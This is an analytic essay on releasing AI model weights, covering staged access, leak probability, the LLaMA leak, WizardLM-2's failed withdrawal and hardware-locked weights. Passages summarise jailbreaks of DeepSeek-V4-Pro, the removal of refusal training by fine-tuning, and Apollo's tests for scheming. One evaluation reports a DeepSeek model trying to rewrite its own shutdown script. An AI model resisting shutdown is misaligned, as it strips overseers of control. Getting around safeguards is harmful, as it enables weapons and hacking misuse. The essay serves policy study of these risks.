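Mistakes in released weights also persist, because the weights cannot be recalled and some users will never install a correction. A researcher may need the faulty version to study the fault, while a hospital using the same model needs the corrected one. When the weights are public, each can choose a version, but the hospital has to know that a correction exists.

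### Concentrated power

If only a few companies hold the strongest models, they decide what everyone else may do with them. Kapoor and colleagues call this unilateral control over acceptable behaviour and compare it to the power of social media platforms. Solaiman adds that these companies are often based in Western countries but serve users worldwide, so their products spread their cultural values. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who led the 2023 paper urging caution about open release, told MIT Technology Review that preventing mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models.

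The AI Frontiers essay describes a future of "digital feudalism" in which businesses and public agencies automate their work but have to rent the tools from a handful of firms. It cites more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen as evidence that many people want to adapt models themselves. Greater variety could also make society less vulnerable to a single flaw. But Tse and colleagues point out that applications built on the same few open models can all inherit the same fault. Thousands of Llama variants therefore offer less protection than the same number of independently developed models would.

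Publishing a model also doesn't give people the means to make the next one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and they expect open models to do little to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, also reject the idea that open weights are a cure-all for democratising AI. Supporters of openness also have their own interests. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* observes that the chipmaker Nvidia gains when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

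Keeping models closed may also be hard to reverse. Tech Policy Press published an argument that closed services make money by becoming expensive to leave. A business that spends years building on one company's model may not be able to switch cheaply when an open alternative appears. The earlier case for waiting depends on a developer being able to host a model for a year and then publish it, losing only that year's benefits. If customers become dependent in the meantime, waiting also has a lasting downside.

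Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can still open a closed model later. That is true of a single model but not necessarily of a market, since publishing old weights doesn't give customers back the years they spent building on a closed service. However, a developer can withhold one especially dangerous model without ending competition, as long as slightly weaker open models remain available. By Raschka's figures, the best open models are about three months behind the best closed ones. Whether that is close enough to preserve competition depends on how much customers need the very best model, and the AI Frontiers essay assumes that many will.

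## The case for widening access in stages before weights leave the developer

A developer can accept that publishing weights is permanent and still publish them, provided it first gathers evidence that the release will be safe. Thinking Machines Lab set out this position in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), soon after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company rejects indiscriminate publication but worries that without strong open models, a few laboratories will hold most of the expertise. Its rule is to choose the most open form of access the evidence supports, then use what it learns at that stage to decide on the next step.

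Thinking Machines asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" around it is ready. The first question covers which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The second covers everyone else's defences, such as whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress. These defences can improve while the model stays the same, so a model too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable next year. Tse and colleagues similarly weigh a model's abilities, likely users and likely settings against the harm a society can absorb.

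Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore suggests intermediate stages, including a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders.

Waiting can also make a model less dangerous if defenders use the time to prepare. In the earlier argument, the developer waited only to learn whether its model was dangerous. In the invented example there, the model had a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and waiting was worth 8 units. If a year of preparation cut that chance to 10 per cent, waiting would be worth 9, and publishing immediately would be better only if its first-year benefit exceeded 5 units instead of 4. The stages can't be too slow, however. Thinking Machines warns that AI advances so quickly that defenders may learn lessons that no longer apply.

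### Testing the model an attacker could make

Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether its weights would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful ability easier to use.

The company's own tests covered the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Other tests covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of software tools. A third set paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Both models performed much like other open-weight models.

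Thinking Machines also gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company ran a fine-tuning study to find out how dangerous the models could become. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This conclusion does not establish how dangerous those existing models are.

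OpenAI tested this worst case in 2025, before it published gpt-oss. If an ordinary model does badly on a dangerous task, it may lack the ability or it may be refusing to help. Someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so OpenAI's researchers did this first and tried to make the model as capable as possible at harmful tasks. They trained it on problems related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They also trained it on cybersecurity exercises called capture-the-flag, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

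They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that included DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The 1.2-point gap in biology mentioned earlier is between gpt-oss-120b and o3. Zhang adds that the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the same test. The gaps between models were small, but they all scored high.

Accounts of OpenAI's conclusion differ in emphasis. Zhang writes that OpenAI found the release could add new biological capabilities. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI judged the model not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Both accounts can be true if the addition was small. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

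Tse and colleagues consider malicious fine-tuning tests necessary before any open-weight release, because ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum an attacker could achieve. But even fine-tuning tests cover only the methods their designers try. An attacker might combine the model with another one, edit its weights directly or use a training technique invented after the test.

The limits of safety testing are a serious difficulty for a position that relies on evidence to justify release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of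 mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring and patching that model, but a developer that publishes weights after equally inconclusive results has much less room for error.

Thinking Machines would like to avoid the problem by removing dangerous specialist knowledge while keeping a model's general intelligence. It calls this an open research question, and results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but report that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

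### Tiers and a two-week hold

Evidence can guide a release only if the developer has decided what kind of access each result would lead to. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. They expect that most models can remain fully open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but offers clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers would be able to download it. Biomedical collections such as UK Biobank and the American genetic database dbGaP already vet researchers and hold them to security standards. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to its raw weights.

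The proposal leaves AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity to set the thresholds. It also allows for the possibility that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, so most of the world would never get to use them. Staging therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer will eventually publish the weights.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a "green" model with ordinary documentation and monitoring if the risk stays acceptable even after others maliciously alter it. For a "yellow" model, the developer can stage the release, restrict access to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding whether to release the weights. The developer suspends the release of a "red" model.

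They cite Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example, though Z.ai helped write their framework. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls, and that it gave selected security partners special access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

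Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, on the evening of 28 August. According to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026), the licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. It requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. That requirement would not apply to a small criminal group, which might ignore the licence anyway.

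The hold gave defenders some time. With the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Once a project's maintainers fix a flaw and its users install the fix, an attacker with GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit that flaw. Early access for defenders can therefore do lasting good even though the model can't be patched after release. But Z.ai had reserved some exploit features for vetted partners, and any restriction that ran on its servers no longer applied to people who downloaded the weights.

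*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. It also reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still withholding the main model's weights. Withholding one model in a family protects against misuse only if the others lack the dangerous ability.

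### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. The company reaffirmed that it would keep releasing open weights, but for the first time stated when it would not. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosted service and weight release now require separate approvals, so a model may be approved for one but not the other.

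DeepSeek gives each model separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI, because a model with a mediocre overall score could still be the most dangerous in one area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
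| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without external filters; consideration of a phased release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

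A red-line analysis estimates how close a model comes to outcomes the company treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote.

The tests without filters matter because DeepSeek's safeguards run on its servers and aren't part of the weights. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them. A developer that tested only its hosted service would have seen the lower figure.

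Cheng (程, 2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek commits to recording severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution for each risk. Recording the cumulative contribution responds to the worry that many small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend means the threshold should change.

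Outsiders will find it hard to check whether DeepSeek follows these rules. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee's members, at least seven in number, come from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, though the committee may invite outside experts. The company does require its safety evaluation teams to be independent of those that manage releases.

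The document had also disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), which relied on copies that users had saved. The removal doesn't prove that DeepSeek abandoned the policy, but a rule that a company can take down within a day is a weak assurance about releasing weights, which can't be undone.

### Research without a copy of the weights

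Outside researchers are often the first people a developer considers giving more access. Many can work through a chat window or an API, for example to measure how often a model gives biased answers. Others need to see or change what happens inside the model.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model produces its answers, need access to its activations and often its weights. To estimate what a malicious user could turn the model into, testers have to fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues also recommend pruning it (deleting some of its weights), editing it directly and merging it with other models. They conclude that auditors of a model intended for open release need full access to its weights and internal states.

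Auditors can do much of this work without holding the weights, through the remote "de facto white-box" access that Casper, Kolt and their co-authors described. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access outside researchers need and recommends that developers build research APIs. An auditor who needs to prune or merge a model could do so on the developer's hardware, and the developer could delete the altered copy afterwards.

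Remote access does make some research harder. To test how harmful a model could become in the worst case, testers need to fine-tune it on harmful examples. A commercial fine-tuning service may reject those examples, so the developer has to exempt the testers. The host can also watch what the testers do and end their access, which is a problem if they are about to publish embarrassing findings. A hospital that can't let patient records leave its premises may need a local copy of the model, or a secure arrangement that both it and the developer trust.

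Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that sandboxes and vetted access need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. Sending a laboratory the weights might be cheaper for a developer. The main reason to pay for remote access is that developers can add researchers without creating more copies of the weights.

### Does the line fall at publication or at custody?

A developer may already have given copies of a model to vetted outsiders before the model reaches public download, where Zhang draws the boundary. If one of those outsiders leaks the weights, the public can get the model even though the developer never decided to publish it.

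Suppose that n outsiders hold copies and that each has a probability q of leaking the weights. If their leaks are independent, the probability that nobody leaks is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured q for real laboratories.

| Number of holders (n) | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
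|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

When the chance of a leak is small, it is roughly the number of holders, n, times each holder's risk, q. Doubling either the number of holders or the time they hold the weights therefore roughly doubles the risk. If each holder's risk is 0.1 per cent per year, ten holders together have about a 1 per cent chance of a leak in one year and nearly 5 per cent over five years.

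Some holders are more likely to leak the weights than others, and the least careful can account for most of the total risk. If a developer adds one laboratory with a 10 per cent risk of a leak to ten laboratories with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the total rises from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Large programmes probably have to admit less secure institutions, so the risk per holder (q) may rise with the number of holders (n). Meta's programme to share LLaMA with approved researchers failed in 2023 when the weights leaked.

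Assuming that leaks are independent can overstate the danger. Several laboratories might use the same storage software, and one flaw in it could expose all their copies at once. If each laboratory's risk stays the same, the chance of at least one leak is lower when leaks tend to happen together.

On these numbers, a programme with ten careful holders is very different from publication, but one with a thousand is closer to publication than to the small programme. The developer loses technical control when the first copy leaves its computers. Until a copy leaks or the developer publishes the weights, though, it can still try to reverse the decision by asking every holder to delete the file, which may work if the holders are few and honest.

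If only a small group of vetted researchers receives the weights, treating publication as the point when release becomes irreversible is a reasonable approximation. With a large verified-download tier like the one Özcan and colleagues propose, the more important point is when the weights leave the developer's custody, and the developer should treat an eventual leak as likely. The developer can serve a thousand researchers on its own hardware without increasing the number of parties that hold the weights, though it still has to secure the original weights and prevent users from reconstructing them through the interface.

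### Rivals' releases and flaws found too late

A careful developer can't prevent a less careful one from publishing a similar model. Özcan and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. They also object that OpenAI judged its model against a shifting standard, using an internal framework without outside oversight.

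DeepSeek's rules use this shifting baseline to assign a model's tier. If DeepSeek has an L2 model in June and a rival publishes a more dangerous open-weight model in July, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. The company can then publish it under standard procedures without a red-line analysis, even though the model is as dangerous as before. If every developer followed this rule, only the first to reach a new level of danger would face the stricter checks. In practice, that developer might have no such rule.

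Relative comparisons make some sense, because withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already available. But they don't show whether the existing level of risk is tolerable. Applying a fixed red line to every release, including L1 models, would deal with this problem, but developers would sometimes have to withhold a model that adds almost no risk.

Staging also helps little if the important flaw appears after the last stage. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards warns that once someone shares a way around a published model's safeguards, others can use it indefinitely.

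A longer hold makes it more likely that a serious flaw is found before the weights are released. Suppose a model has one such flaw, that the chance of finding it on any given day is the same for as long as it remains unfound, and that finding it takes m days on average. The chance of finding it during a hold of h days is then 1 − e^(−h/m), where e is about 2.718.

If misuse takes 30 days on average to discover, as assumed earlier, a 14-day hold would have about a 37 per cent chance of catching the flaw. If discovery took 180 days on average, the chance would be about 7 per cent. A 93-day hold would raise these chances to about 95 and 40 per cent, but a rival might well publish a comparable model in the meantime.

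Even a long period of hosted access may not reveal flaws that appear only when people alter the weights, because ordinary customers can't alter them. Before anyone can download the model, the developer has to look for those flaws itself or let outside testers fine-tune and edit the model on its hardware.

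## Can released weights be taken back?

Meta and Microsoft have each tried to withdraw a model after people outside the company had its weights. Meta's model leaked in 2023, and Microsoft's researchers published theirs too early in 2024. Both companies got copies taken off major websites, but neither could get every copy back.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to people who applied. It considered applications from universities, industry laboratories, governments and civil society case by case, and recipients had to accept a licence that allowed only non-commercial use.

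On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People using a torrent download pieces of a file from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. The same day, somebody mockingly proposed that Meta add the link to the official instructions on its code page. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that several torrents were soon available. In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, an engineer said he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and that they matched.

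The leaker had also accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, noticed that the link still worked and published a tool that used it. Meta disabled the link within a couple of hours, but Presser put the files on other storage and changed the tool to fetch them from there. The tool downloaded all four models, about 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours by torrent.

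On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and it did. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's tool. In the notice, Meta (2023) also claimed that most or all of the forks (copies of the tool that other GitHub users had made) infringed its rights. GitHub took the tool down the next day. Such a removal may be temporary, because a user can object, and GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has gone to court, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

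Meta sent its first takedown requests three days after the torrent appeared. The file takes six hours to copy, so if everyone who had the weights passed them to one new person every six hours, a single copy would become 4,096 in that time. Nobody knows how many copies were actually made, and many people who download a file never share it. But Meta could only ask for the removal of copies it could find, and it depended on websites being willing to comply.

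### What people built, and what harm they did

Within weeks, people were running LLaMA on much cheaper hardware than Meta had used to train it. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest model on a single data-centre processor, and that Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on ordinary computers. Its developers still maintain it, and many current tools for running models locally depend on it.

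Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They reported that it performed comparably to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models at a modest cost. They put a demonstration online but held back the weights while they talked to Meta about releasing them. When the demonstration gave false and troubling answers, they took it down. They could still withdraw Alpaca because the public had used it only through Stanford's website.

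The harm people attributed to LLaMA in those months was mild. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) reproduces a letter that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June 2023. The senators wrote that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they mentioned the Alpaca demonstration. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They could easily imagine spammers and criminals adopting the model, but named no victim of a crime committed with it.

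Somebody also built a LLaMA chatbot for the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Its maker said he had downloaded the weights legitimately, so this misuse may not have resulted from the leak. That March, The Verge quoted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who knew of no documented malicious use of any language model. As with any downloaded weights, the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that LLaMA did no harm.

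### A permanent leak or a weak gate

People who think releasing weights is a different kind of risk can point out that Meta couldn't recall LLaMA despite having money, lawyers and a licence. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in the worst position, because most of the public still couldn't easily use it but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Takedown notices made that imbalance worse, because they mainly deter people willing to comply.

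The leak is also evidence against handing weights to vetted outsiders. Meta never decided to publish LLaMA, but its restrictions on who could have a copy lasted a week. The senators argued that Meta should have expected the leak, and asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead. The number of researchers matters because each additional holder adds to the chance of a leak, as the earlier custody calculation showed. In 2019 OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with only four research organisations, and there was no known leak before it published the model.

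One leak doesn't prove that every restricted download will leak, and Meta didn't treat it as a reason to stop. A spokesperson told Vice that Meta's approach still balanced "responsibility and openness" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company would continue its open research.

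On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, including versions without the extra training that makes a model refuse requests. The replacement time T for LLaMA was therefore at most about four and a half months. The leaked copies will last indefinitely, but after Llama 2's release anyone looking for a model of that quality without refusal training could download a newer one from Meta.

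Presser made a similar argument at the time. He recalled that people had called the full GPT-2 dangerous too, and that four years later hardly anyone cared about it. This is a good argument about weak models, but it doesn't apply to a model that could do serious damage before a replacement appears. Presser also thought that giving individuals such tools might become dangerous within ten years.

### WizardLM-2 and the copies that survived

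Meta was trying to undo somebody else's leak, but in April 2024 Microsoft tried to undo its own release. A group of its researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, they said they had accidentally missed a required test for toxicity (offensive or harmful output). Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) cites an employee who said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication.

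The deletion came too late to withdraw WizardLM-2. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had put the largest version on its service almost as soon as it appeared, and then ran its own toxicity test. Outsiders could do the missing test, but Microsoft could no longer use the result to decide whether to release the model.

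More than two years later, the model was still easy to find. A copy posted by the user alpindale, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in one month in mid-2026. Featherless, a commercial host, still offered the model in May 2026 on its page *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024). The page lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that gives people permanent permission to copy and share the work. Microsoft was therefore in a weaker legal position than Meta, whose licence for LLaMA was far more restrictive.

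WizardLM-2 still reaches far fewer people than popular current models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which gets about 300 times as many downloads a month. The withdrawal may explain some of that gap, but much of it surely comes from age, since few people choose a two-year-old model when better ones are free. The failed withdrawal also added little risk, because Microsoft's researchers had made the largest version by fine-tuning a public model from the French company Mistral, and Mistral released its own instruction-following version of that model the same week.

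Deleting the official copy can make things worse for careful users. In *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, ethanc8 (26 April 2024) listed surviving copies of the WizardLM group's older models, which had also disappeared, but had not checked them against the originals and advised caution. Someone could add a flaw to such a copy, and a user without the original would have trouble noticing. Users now seem to expect withdrawals. When Microsoft removed its Mage-Flow image models from Hugging Face in 2026, people shared mirrors and advised one another to make backups, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*.

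A complete recall is difficult because every holder has to cooperate. Suppose each holder independently has a 95 per cent chance of deleting its copy when asked. With ten holders, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. With a hundred holders, it is about 0.6 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and it is optimistic because people who want to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it.

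### Withdrawing a hosted model

Anthropic's withdrawal of two hosted models in June 2026 was far more complete. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company an export-control directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Under the directive, Anthropic needed a licence to make them available to any foreign person, even one living in the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

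The government cited as its reason a possible jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, in this case those against hacking. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

So a developer can withdraw a hosted model almost completely and later put it back. A host can also undo a smaller mistake without withdrawing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. Neither company had to find its users or persuade them to delete anything.

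The June withdrawal was also much broader than the government's concern, which was foreign access to the models' hacking abilities. American hospitals and software companies lost the models too. Corgea, a security company, says the order covered Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens. Whether the withdrawal prevented any attacks is unknown.

The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download it and run it on their own hardware. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, although Z.ai must have been preparing the release long before 12 June. Users who wanted a model that the US government couldn't switch off now had another option, though it may not have been as good as Fable 5. If the government had found the same kind of jailbreak in GLM-5.2, it could have ordered American companies to stop serving the model, but it couldn't have disabled the copies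 people had already downloaded.

### A known flaw in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Developers would rarely need to withdraw a model if they could repair it. In May 2026, the testing organisation FAR.AI examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model also available through DeepSeek's API. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every harmful request the testers made directly. They then tried three ways of getting around its refusals, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The methods took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work, and each succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time.

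Someone had already shared the quickest jailbreak method on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not just superficially compliant.

FAR.AI ran all these tests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have changed the model or blocked the known wording for everyone. It had apparently done neither effectively. Hosting lets a developer patch a model, but users are no safer until the developer does so. On the requests FAR.AI tried, the hosted service gave little more protection than a download would have.

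DeepSeek can still fix the flaw for all its API users at once, but every downloaded copy of V4-Pro will keep it until the holder replaces or alters that copy.

Unpatchable flaws also change how researchers should disclose what they find. A researcher who finds a hole in ordinary software usually tells the maker and waits for a fix before publishing the details. FAR.AI likewise reports patchable flaws to developers, but it shares unpatchable ones with the wider community so that businesses and governments can protect themselves. With published weights, disclosure may never become safe, because the details help attackers for as long as anyone uses the model. But keeping them secret leaves honest users unaware of the problem.

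### What others can still control

Even after a developer has lost control of a published model, other companies and governments can make it harder to get or use. They can act at chokepoints, meaning places that many users have to pass through, although no single chokepoint reaches everyone. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

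Removing a model from Hugging Face makes it harder to find, because so many people look for models there. The site removed LLaMA when Meta asked, and in 2022 it took down GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on millions of hateful posts. But it doesn't always apply its rules evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had deleted models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice while keeping similar ones of Joe Biden.

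Few people can run the largest models on their own hardware, and a company that serves a model through its own API can control its customers' use just as the original developer could. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls on AI, urges policymakers to pay more attention to such companies.

This partly restores the developer's lost powers, but it divides them among many companies. A customer blocked by one host can go to another, perhaps in a different country. A cloud company that only rents out machines sees much less than one that answers requests, because it may not know which programs its customers are running. People can run small models on their own computers without approval from either kind of company, as Willison did with LLaMA on his laptop.

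Export law works better on future releases than on existing copies. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion introduced controls on the weights of closed models and exempted open ones. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" while harming innovation and American influence. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) reported that the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. China was also considering limits on exporting AI, including open-weight models. These measures could stop a company from publishing its next model or make that model harder to build, but they can't retrieve weights already released.

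American courts may also limit what the US government can require before developers publish weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case it does.

Licences give the developer some remaining power, but only over people it can identify. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project about altered versions of its Llama models. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project removed the altered versions from all the repositories it controlled. Unlike an anonymous group with a copy on its own disk, the project had a public name, an email address and something to lose. It also had no control over copies that other people had already taken from its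 pages.

Tracing a leak can help identify the person responsible, but it can't bring the file back. Meta had sent the LLaMA leaker a personal download link, so it could presumably have matched the link to an application, though it refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. A developer could also make tiny changes to the weights it gives each recipient, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. The threat of exposure might make recipients more careful. Tracing is of little use in a public release, where everybody gets the same file and may not have to give a name.

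These controls make misuse harder, especially for people who need a large model and don't know how to run it themselves. They do least against skilled groups with their own hardware. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* recommends rules for whoever controls each decision about an AI system. It would have governments block a release only when rules on products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time, and it accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for blocking a release. This approach depends on somebody recognising the danger before publication, because governments can't block a release afterwards.

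### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer might keep the ability to withdraw a model by distributing weights that work only on certain chips. It would encrypt the weights and keep the key. Each approved chip would contain a secret code, built in by the manufacturer, that the chip's owner couldn't read. When a user started the model, the chip would use this code to sign a statement describing its hardware and software, a step called remote attestation. The developer's server would check the statement and send the key in a form that only that chip could use. The chip would then decrypt the weights in protected memory, where the machine's owner couldn't copy them.

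Cloud companies already sell a version of this technology, called confidential computing, which hides customers' data from the cloud company. For locked weights, it would instead hide the model from the customer. Researchers have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in which security hardware attached to an AI chip would check that the chip's use complied with agreed rules.

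For example, if each key expired after 30 days, the developer could revoke the model by refusing to renew the keys. It could also require updates by renewing keys only for machines that had installed the latest version. It wouldn't have to monitor what people asked the model. A hospital could use a locked model on its own premises without sending patient records elsewhere, and the developer could still withdraw the model within a month. That is slower than closing an API, but much faster than waiting for thousands of people to delete their copies.

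As Casper and colleagues observed, such a model isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because its users can't run it without the developer's cooperation. They also couldn't fine-tune it or study its internal workings unless the developer allowed it. Locked weights are better understood as hosted access that runs on the customer's machine. Users would lose many of the benefits of permanence. A government that can make Anthropic disable Fable 5 could also order a developer to stop renewing keys. An activist would again depend on a company's permission, and a researcher might find that last year's version no longer starts.

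The lock also has to survive attacks by people who own the chip and can spend months on it. If one of them extracts the decrypted weights from a single machine, they can publish them as an ordinary file that runs anywhere, and expiring keys no longer matter. Each approved chip adds a possible source of leaks, as each laboratory does in the custody calculation, though a well-made chip may be harder to break into than a careless laboratory. For now, locked weights might suit a developer that wants to serve a few hundred hospitals or research groups without giving them usable copies. Locking does not restrict models that are already public, which run on any machine with enough memory.

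## What does it cost to remove safeguards from released weights?

For most released models, the main remaining safeguard is their training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have been removing this safeguard from published models since 2023 to find out how hard it is. In the main experiments, the computing cost a few thousand dollars at most, and in one case nothing.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

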